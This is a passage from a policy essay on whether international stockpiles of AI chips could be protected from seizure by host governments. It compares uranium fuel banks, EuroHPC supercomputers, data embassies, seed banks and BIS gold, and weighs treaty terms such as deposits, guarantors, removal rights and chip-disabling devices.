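A host that seized a single data centre would not match the leader's computing power, so it would not catch up that quickly. But Gan also assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Under that assumption, after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up, even if it had seized nothing. The exact numbers depend on assumptions about what each country values, which nobody has measured. It is more believable that a growing stock of chips becomes more tempting to seize each year, whereas the uranium bank cannot hold more than sixty cylinders.

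### What would slow the host down

Electricity is a small obstacle for most hosts. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, 100,000 H100s need about 100 megawatts, which the host's own grid would already be supplying. Inspectors could switch everything off as they left, but the host could switch it back on unless the inspectors had broken something hard to replace.

The chips would be much harder to move than uranium, because few other buildings have enough power and cooling. That makes a seized data centre an easy target, since governments that wanted to destroy the chips would know where they were, whereas they do not know where Iran's uranium is. Iran deliberately attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, according to *AI Sovereignty* (2026).

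Spare parts would matter more in the long run than in the first few months. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Meta's software handled nearly all the interruptions automatically, and a host without such software would struggle at first. However, only about 220 of the interruptions came from faults in the chips or their memory. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its chips in a year, so a host with no spares could still finish a long training run.

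Finding people who can train an advanced model would be a bigger problem for many countries. Scher and colleagues note that the DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 authors. They also quote David Luan, who then led an Amazon AI laboratory, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. China or Britain could put together a team. A small country that had attracted data centres with cheap electricity might not be able to, and the technicians who replace broken servers would be little help in training a model. This obstacle is likely to shrink as AI systems do more of the research.

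The host would also lose the operator's passwords, management software and technical support. But it could wipe the machines and install free software, since today's chips generally have no lock to stop them working for a new owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates built-in controls that could enforce a treaty as among the least developed of 20 hardware measures. The most important ones need between 18 months and four years of development, then another four years to spread widely enough.

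Ansari argues that such controls need only reveal tampering, not make it impossible. That is a sensible standard for inspections, but revealing tampering would do little to restrain a host that had already expelled the inspectors, just as the seals at Yongbyon did not restrain North Korea. A casing that destroys the chip when opened would be more useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version of this device in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

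The host's gain also depends heavily on whether the data centre contains model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. With the weights of an advanced model, the host could use that model almost immediately, without any training. Without them, it could still start from a free model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed their limit by mid-2025, many of them public.

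Monitoring a model conflicts with protecting it from the host. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre, so that inspectors can watch every copy. But if the host later expels the inspectors, it gets a finished model along with the chips. Keeping the weights somewhere else would protect them better from the host.

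Finally, chips lose value much faster than uranium, because they wear out with use and newer ones make them obsolete. Gan assumes the world's computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, chips that provided 0.5% of it would provide only about 0.03% two years later, so a tribunal that ordered the host to return them would recover very little of their original value. If the treaty also limited the production of new chips, the old ones would keep more of their value. They might even become more dangerous as methods improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year.

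### Foreign companies in the building

A host would find the chips harder to use if a foreign company had been running them. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, studied 775 data-centre projects outside the United States to find out how often foreign companies run the chips. The projects were in 123 countries and represented about $360 billion of existing and planned investment.

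| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Domestic company or body, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | Under 1% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Foreign companies therefore ran projects accounting for about 49% of the investment. The paper's figure of 53% includes Chinese companies operating in China. The foreign share is about three quarters if we leave out projects with no known operator. The data end in the third quarter of 2024 and cover China poorly, and investment is only a rough guide to the number of chips.

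Richardson and colleagues studied how a government could regulate data centres abroad through its own companies. That power over companies could also make seizure less rewarding. If a host seized an American company's data centre, the US government could order the company to withdraw its engineers, cancel the host's access to its software and stop sending parts. The host could not easily turn to another supplier, since every AI project in the study whose chips the researchers could identify used American designs.

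Older nationalisations suggest that this kind of pressure does not always work. When Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, the British staff left, but Iran's main problem was a boycott that stopped most of its oil exports. When Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company in 1956, most of the foreign pilots walked out in September, but Egypt kept ships moving with its own pilots and new recruits. A host that wanted chips for its own AI programme would not need customers, so its problem would be more like Egypt's, although a canal pilot is probably easier to replace than a team of AI researchers.

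None of this would restrain the country that hosts the most hardware. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, where American companies run most of the large data centres. The US government would have access to the staff, the software and probably the model weights, and it would be very hard to punish. If a treaty left chips where they are, its biggest host would therefore also be the party most able to violate it.

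### Which terms of the inequality change

In the seizure inequality, chips mainly increase V, the value of the asset, and s, the share of it that the host can use. How much s increases depends heavily on the host.

| | Uranium bank in Kazakhstan | 100,000 chips, host with few AI experts | 100,000 chips, host with a strong AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value (V) | Modest, as reactor fuel | High during a pause | High during a pause |
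| Usable share (s) | Almost none for weapons | Low at first, unless weights are on site | High within days or weeks |
| Legal and diplomatic losses (L) | Trust and standing as a host | The same, plus future chip supplies | Smaller if it makes its own chips |
| Chance and cost of punishment (p × P) | Sanctions, probably slow | Sanctions, or an attack on the building | Low for a great power |

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a host bound by a full set of immunities expected to lose 65 by seizing the stock. If a crisis made the stock worth 1,000, the host would gain from seizing it once it could use more than 6.5% of it. Kazakhstan could not use even that share of the uranium for weapons, but a country with a few hundred good AI researchers could very likely use that share of a stock of chips.

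One can still reasonably argue that legal status would protect chips in a host country with few experts. Such a host would have trouble using seized chips and would lose its supply of new ones, so the added consequences of breaking a treaty might be enough to deter it. The argument is much weaker for the United States and China, the hosts that matter most.

The biggest unknown is how long a capable team would need to get a seized data centre working. Nobody seems to have published a test, though one would not be hard to run. A government could give a good team a large cluster without the operator's passwords, staff or spare parts, and measure how long it took to start a stable training run. The IAEA's experts thought other governments would need three months to respond to the seizure of an enrichment plant. If the team needed six months, those governments would have twice that long. If it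 needed a week, the host could pass the draft treaty's limit before most governments had agreed on a statement.

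## Could stronger terms protect AI hardware?

If a capable host can get a seized data centre running within days, an agreement like Kazakhstan's would mainly settle who owed damages later. The drafters of an AI treaty could ask for much stronger terms, such as money the host would forfeit or a right to remove the chips. The three views differ on whether such terms would help. People who trust legal status would welcome any term that increased the penalty for a breach. The planners of 1946 would have wanted terms that left the host with little it could use, or that helped other countries respond in time. Sceptics would ask whether a term would still work after the host stopped cooperating, which is a fair test of any of these terms.

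The drafters would not have to start from nothing, because several governments already host computers that belong to someone else and have legal protection.

### Supercomputers that belong to the EU

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers and places them in member states. Under its 2021 founding regulation (EUR-Lex), it owns the largest machines outright, and an organisation in the host country runs them. JUPITER, Germany's most powerful supercomputer, belongs to EuroHPC on these terms. EuroHPC also buys and owns the AI supercomputers for its "AI factories", centres that help companies and researchers develop AI (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, 2024). The EU had chosen 19 AI factories by 2026.

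In January 2026 the EU added a bigger kind of site, the AI gigafactory. In *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the Council of the European Union expects each gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful AI factories. Private companies will pay for most of each gigafactory, so EuroHPC will own much less of it.

| Type of machine | Owner | Most the EU will pay | How long EuroHPC keeps its share |
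|---|---|---|---|
| Largest supercomputers | EuroHPC | 50% of the purchase cost | At least five years |
| Mid-range supercomputers | EuroHPC and the host country or countries | 35% of the purchase cost | Until the machine has fully depreciated |
| AI gigafactories | EuroHPC owns the part that the EU paid for | 17% of the cost of the computing equipment | At least five years |

If a gigafactory had 100,000 identical chips and the EU paid the full 17%, EuroHPC would own about 17,000 of them. A host government could seize the other 83,000 without taking EU property, although it might break other EU rules. The EU can also buy computing time instead of equipment, in which case EuroHPC would own nothing there.

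EuroHPC signs its contracts with the organisations that run the machines, not with governments. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's draft *Hosting Agreement* (2022), which names the Greek research network GRNET as the host, makes the operator responsible for security and requires it to keep the machine separate from national computing systems, physically if possible. GRNET has since signed a hosting agreement, and its supercomputer, DAEDALUS, opened in October 2026.

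The draft provides for agreed damages and insurance, but it excuses the operator when events beyond its control, such as war, terrorism or insurrection, prevent it from doing its job. If the operator's own government ordered it to hand over the machine, the operator would probably claim the same excuse. EuroHPC would then have to pursue the government, which did not sign the contract.

The government does have obligations under the *Protocol (No 7) on the Privileges and Immunities of the European Union*, which also covers EuroHPC. The protocol exempts EU premises from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation. National authorities may not subject other EU property to any "administrative or legal measure of constraint" without authorisation from the EU's Court of Justice. A EuroHPC machine usually stands in the operator's building, so the rule for other property is probably the one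 that protects it.

The second rule has an advantage over the 1946 Convention, though it looks weaker because the Court could allow a seizure. Unlike the Convention, it gives a host with a genuine grievance a court to ask for permission, so a member state that sends in the police to take EU property without asking has no good excuse.

Police in an EU member state have ignored a related rule, which protects the EU's archives, at least once. On 6 July 2016 Slovenian authorities searched their country's central bank during an investigation of its officials. They took documents belonging to the European Central Bank, as well as IT equipment, according to Agence Europe's *Slovenia brought before Court for breach of duty in loyal cooperation*. Almost four and a half years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-316/19 Commission v Slovenia* (2020) found that Slovenia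 had breached the protection of the EU's archives and then failed to cooperate properly in undoing the damage. Slovenia was on good terms with the EU and was not trying to acquire its property, yet its police still seized the documents before the legal question was settled.

Nobody is known to have tried to seize a EuroHPC machine, and the hosts have little reason to. The EU's share of the computing time on the largest machines cannot exceed half, and the host country, or the group of countries that paid with it, gets the rest. A host that seized a machine would gain only the time it was not already using. This arrangement seems to protect the machines more reliably than the protocol does, and an AI treaty could copy it by giving hosts a generous share of the permitted computing.

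### Data embassies

Estonia, by contrast, worries that it might lose control of its own territory. In 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg to set up a "data embassy". It keeps copies of its most important records, such as the land and population registers, on its own servers in a data centre that Luxembourg's government runs. If an invader or a cyberattack shut down the computers in Tallinn, the Estonian state could keep working from the copies.

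Estonia and Luxembourg wrote a new treaty because the ordinary law on embassies was not designed for a server room with no diplomats. The treaty makes the room inviolable and protects its equipment and data from search, requisition, and seizure to satisfy a court judgment. Luxembourg has never had much reason to break it, since the servers are ordinary and Estonia keeps the original records at home.

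Other countries have copied the idea, often with less protection. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Bahrain passed a decree in 2018 under which a foreign customer's data in a Bahraini data centre stays under the law of the customer's own country. This protects the data from Bahraini courts but does not protect the machines. In February 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for "virtual data embassies" as part of a wider agreement on AI.

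Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would offer foreign governments and companies three kinds of hub. In the most protected kind, a foreign government would have a data centre for its own use, with privileges and immunities set by treaty. In the least protected kind, a Saudi provider would run the centre and foreign law would apply only to the customers' data.

The difference between data and equipment matters a great deal in the Gulf, because the host often owns the equipment. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares four large American deals there. In one, the Saudi state company HUMAIN is expected to own and run an entire cluster, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips. In another, Microsoft runs its cloud inside data centres owned by G42, an Emirati company the government effectively controls. If a foreign government put a data embassy in a building like HUMAIN's, Saudi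 Arabia could respect it fully, return or delete the guest's files, and then use the chips however it liked. Data embassies are therefore a useful template for protecting model weights, but only the Estonian kind, in which the guest state has its own room and servers, would protect AI hardware.

### Uranium, seeds and gold

Some older stockpiles have terms that the uranium bank in Kazakhstan lacks. Russia owns the uranium at Angarsk, and no immunity protects it. But in 2010 Russia promised to promptly issue every licence needed to move and export the uranium once the IAEA's Director General gave notice. Anton Khlopkov, a Russian nuclear policy specialist, explains in Yudin that the Director General does not need approval from Russia or the IAEA's Board for each delivery. The Board might include the countries that had cut off the buyer's fuel.

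This removes the most respectable way to stop a shipment, which is to delay the paperwork. But Russia still has to issue the licences. If it refused, the agreement provides only for consultations, and Russia can end the agreement on a year's notice.

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, adopted in 2001, provides for evacuating the large crop seed collections that international research centres hold, some of them in countries that are not always peaceful. If war or anything else threatens a collection, the treaty's secretary must help to move it, but only "with the approval of the host country". The rule therefore helps when the threat is a flood or a rebellion, but not when it is the host government, which can refuse approval.

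One of these centres, ICARDA, had its main collection near Aleppo in Syria. By the time the civil war cut its staff off from the store, it had sent copies of most of its seeds abroad, many of them to the Svalbard vault in Norway. From 2015 it used those copies to rebuild the collection in Lebanon and Morocco. Model weights are at least as easy to copy as seeds, but the owner of AI chips would have to move the chips themselves.

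Since 1930, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel-based bank for central banks, has had one of the widest immunities. Its charter protects its own property and everything others deposit with it from expropriation, requisition, seizure and confiscation "in time of peace and in time of war". Governments also may not stop it from moving gold.

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Three days later, a German official made the directors of the Czechoslovak national bank sign an order for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to transfer 23.1 tonnes of gold to the German central bank. The BIS held this gold for the Czechoslovak bank at the Bank of England. The signatures were genuine and the directors had the authority to give the order, so the BIS carried it out. Sir John Simon, the British finance minister, later told Parliament that the BIS's immunities had prevented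 the government from stepping in.

The second order was for about 27 tonnes of gold that the national bank kept at the Bank of England in its own name. The BIS's immunity did not cover this gold, so Britain was free to block the order, and the gold stayed in London. The immunity thus did real harm, because it kept a friendly government from blocking the first order, for which Germany had used the owner's own signature. Neither Switzerland, where the BIS was based, nor Britain, where the gold was held, had seized anything.

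Someone could do the same with AI hardware by capturing an administrator who knows the passwords.

### What an AI agreement could add

The drafters could combine some of these ideas with terms from other treaties. The table shows which part of the seizure inequality each one mainly affects and how well it meets the sceptics' test.

| Term | What it mainly changes | Does it work after the host stops cooperating? |
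|---|---|---|
| International ownership | Raises L, the host's legal and diplomatic losses | The owner keeps title but loses the chips |
| Narrow emergency exception | Raises p, the chance of punishment | Yes, because the breach is clear sooner |
| Right of removal | Lowers s, the share the host can use | Only if the owner acts before the seizure |
| Rapid arbitration | Raises p | The tribunal can rule, but not enforce |
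| Forfeitable deposit | Raises L | Yes, if the money is abroad |
| Guarantor states | Raises p and P, the cost of punishment | Yes, if the guarantors act |
| Agreed penalties | Raises p | Yes, if other states impose them automatically |

**Ownership** is the easiest of these to arrange, and EuroHPC and the uranium bank both provide models. It lets the agreement use the standard immunities and makes the chips harder to sell. A host could get around it by seizing a substation or cooling plant not listed in the agreement and offering to restore service on its own terms.

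The host could also copy what happened in Prague and force the owner's staff to sign or log in. A clause could void any instruction given from inside the host country after a seizure. That would help a bank, which can refuse to act on an order, but a computer will accept a correct password even if the treaty voids the instruction. It would be safer for people in several other countries to hold the passwords, with no one able to use the system alone. This mainly lowers s, and only until the host wipes the machines and installs its own software.

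**The emergency exception** can be much narrower for a data centre than for a uranium store. Firefighters may need to enter quickly and cut the power, but no fire, flood or gas leak could require anyone to start a computation. The exception could therefore allow the host to switch the chips off but not on, and require the host's people to leave within a day. The Kazakh agreement is a poor precedent because it doesn't define an emergency. CERN's agreement on radiation safety is a better one, since the only security measure it mentions is a request to stop the machines.

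A host could still arrange a false alarm to get soldiers inside. It would gain a day at most before the breach was obvious, whereas the looser Kazakh wording might give it weeks. The host might also plead necessity, a general defence in international law for a state facing a grave and imminent danger. The obligation itself can exclude this defence, so the drafters should exclude it explicitly.

### Getting the chips out

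**A right of removal** would let the owner take the chips away when it became worried, before the host had done anything wrong. The drafters could improve on Angarsk by having the host issue the export licences when the chips arrive, so that it has no licence left to refuse later. American export rules apply to most advanced chips wherever they are, so the owner would need a licence from Washington in advance as well. As at Angarsk, one official should be able to order the move without a vote.

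The EU's gigafactories have nearly the opposite rule. Operators need approval from the governments that funded a gigafactory before they move its critical equipment out of the EU. That makes sense for a project meant to build up European industry, but an international stockpile under such a rule could be stuck in the wrong country.

A large stockpile of AI hardware would be hard to remove quickly to prevent a seizure because of its bulk. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers weighing about 1,600 tonnes, or roughly 80 lorry loads. A crew that packed 500 servers a day would need 25 days, and the host would see the work start on the first day. It could block the road in an afternoon, perhaps by claiming that the lorries were unsafe. Trying to remove the hardware early might also prompt the host to seize it.

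The owner's staff could instead remove a few essential parts from every rack, or trigger a device that ruins the chips, within hours rather than weeks. The host would then have no time to react, unless it first kept the staff away from the machines. An agreement that gave the owner this right would lower s more than one that promised free passage for 80 lorries. It would also be harder to negotiate, because the host would have to accept that foreigners could wreck an expensive building on a suspicion.

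### Faster judges

**Rapid arbitration** would shorten the process in the Kazakh agreement, under which a tribunal might take fifteen months to assemble. The simplest change is to appoint the arbitrators on the day the agreement enters into force, as CERN and Switzerland were supposed to do. Commercial arbitration can be quicker still. Under the rules of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator should decide within five days of receiving a case.

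States have had quick rulings too, with mixed results. In September 2013 Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship registered in the Netherlands, after a protest at an oil platform. The Dutch government went to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea on 21 October. A month later, the tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and crew in return for a €3.6 million bond. Russia refused to take part in the case. It let the crew go around the end of the year under its own amnesty, and kept the ship until the following summer.

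A host that wanted the chips could do the same, and even a host that intended to obey could run them while it waited. A fast ruling is still worth having because governments hesitating over sanctions could point to it, which is why it belongs under p. It would do more if the agreement treated the loss of inspectors' access for, say, 48 hours as a breach until the host proved otherwise. Other states could then act without waiting for the arbitrators.

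### Deposits, guarantors and penalties

**A forfeitable deposit** is money that the host places abroad and loses if it takes the chips. The best precedent is the agreement that ended the Iranian hostage crisis in January 1981. Iran had $1 billion of its frozen assets set aside in an account under the Dutch central bank, to pay American claimants who won their cases before a new tribunal in The Hague. Iran also promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The money already abroad proved reliable, and the account paid out a great deal despite terrible relations between the two countries. But Iran broke its promise to add more after the balance fell below the minimum late in 1992, and the tribunal eventually found it in breach.

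A host government could treat its deposit as the price of seizing the chips. A deposit of $3 billion would match the cost of 100,000 H100s in 2025, but if a treaty had stopped the sale of new chips, a government that wanted them badly might consider that a bargain. The founders would have to base the deposit on what the chips would be worth in a crisis. Nobody can know that value beforehand, and few hosts would agree to deposit that much. The founders could make the deposit easier for a poorer host by building it up from the rent the host receives.

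Governments have also accepted much larger losses abroad. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, but the hope of getting the money back did not make Russia withdraw. Russia may not have expected the freeze, so a deposit announced in advance might still have deterred it.

**Guarantor states** would promise in the treaty to act if the host took the chips. This can make punishment more likely and more severe, though much depends on the wording. In 1839 five great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, and in 1867 a similar group guaranteed Luxembourg's. The Luxembourg guarantee was "collective", and the British foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, soon said this meant no country had to act unless the others did. In August 1914 Germany invaded both countries, and Britain went to war over Belgium but not over Luxembourg.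 Belgium's ports also mattered much more to Britain, so the wording doesn't fully explain the difference.

Germany had inherited Prussia's place among the guarantors of both countries. A host could defeat the clause in the same way if it or an ally were one of the guarantors. An AI agreement should therefore bind each guarantor separately and exclude the host from being one. It should also let guarantors block the international body's accounts and orders if someone captures its staff. The BIS's immunity prevented Britain from doing this in 1939.

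**Agreed penalties** would take effect without a new decision. Chavez reports that Microsoft's agreement with G42 includes financial penalties and arbitration in London, which keeps disputes out of Emirati courts. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking expects penalty clauses for gigafactory operators that do not complete what they promised. Both arrangements bind companies, so a government that owned or controlled the company could keep the chips and let the company pay the penalty.

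The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had stronger terms. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned. Baruch had also wanted to stop vetoes from blocking penalties, but by abolishing the veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

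The EU can collect unpaid fines from a member state by deducting them from its EU funding. In September 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €500,000 for every day that it kept a coal mine at Turow running against the Court's instructions. Poland refused, so the European Commission deducted about €68 million from the EU money due to Poland. The mine was still operating when Poland settled the dispute with the Czech government, which had brought the case. A EuroHPC host could face similar fines. The EU could reliably collect them, but Poland's choice suggests that a government will pay to keep using coal it needs, and presumably AI chips too.

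### How much the terms can add

Most of these terms add a fixed amount to the right-hand side of the inequality, which is a serious weakness because a crisis can multiply the left-hand side. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a host that seized the stockpile under an agreement with full immunities would lose 65. If a crisis makes a stock of chips worth 1,000 and the founders have added a deposit of 60, the host's total loss would be 125.

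| Host | Usable share (s) | Gain from seizure | Cost with deposit | Result for the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few AI experts | 10% | 100 | 125 | Loses 25 |
| Strong AI industry | 80% | 800 | 125 | Gains 675 |
| Strong AI industry, but the owner can ruin nine tenths of the chips | 8% | 80 | 125 | Loses 45 |

The deposit is decisive for the first host, which would otherwise have gained 35. It is almost irrelevant to the second, which would need a deposit more than twelve times as large. For the third, nearly all the protection comes from the ability to ruin most of the chips. If the crisis doubled the value of the chips again, the third host would gain 160 and the deposit would no longer be enough, but losing nine tenths of the chips would still cut the host's gain by nine tenths. Unlike fixed penalties, terms that lower s reduce the host's gain in proportion to the value of the chips.

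This favours the planners of 1946, who relied on what the host could physically do with a stockpile it had seized. Lawyers can answer that the owner needs permission to install a device that ruins the chips, and to keep people on the site who can use it. Only an agreement with the host can give that permission.

### Strong hosts and weak hosts

One objection to stronger terms is that the hosts that most need them would refuse, so the founders would get them only from the hosts that need them least. The United States has about half of the world's computing capacity, and its government has little reason to leave a huge deposit abroad or let foreigners disable chips on its soil. China would probably take the same view. A small country that wanted the investment might accept every term on the list, but a coup, an election or a powerful neighbour could undo its promise.

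Supporters can point out that strong states accept intrusive terms when they get something in return. Germany lets an EU body own JUPITER because German scientists get much of the computing time and the EU pays up to half the cost. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned their medium-range missiles is a harder case, because the two were rivals and the stakes were higher. Each agreed to let in inspectors only because the other did too. For up to 13 years, each side could station them outside a missile plant on the other's territory, at Votkinsk in Russia and at Magna in Utah.

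A similar exchange might work for chips. The United States and China could each place part of their AI hardware in third countries, and the hosts would disable it if its owner broke the agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already mentions this idea. The chips would serve as a deposit that, unlike money, would become more valuable in the same crisis that made cheating attractive. If each country kept 60% of its chips at home, one that broke the agreement would start the new race with only that 60%, while the other could take back all the chips it had placed abroad.

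The founders would not have to trust weak hosts very far. They could give each one a modest number of chips, keep model weights elsewhere, and prefer countries where few people could use seized chips. A new government would then find it hard to profit from taking over the site, even if it rejected the agreement its predecessor signed. A strong neighbour could still invade, so guarantors or the ability to ruin the chips would matter.

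This reply is more convincing for weak hosts than for strong ones. Inspectors outside a factory can watch what comes out, but they cannot stop the owner from using it. The missile treaty gave neither side the power to disable the other's weapons, and the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Washington or Beijing would also press the third countries hard to return the chips, and those countries' own governments might be tempted to keep them. An exchange of chips might be negotiable if both powers feared the race more than they feared each other, but no great power has yet agreed to anything like it.
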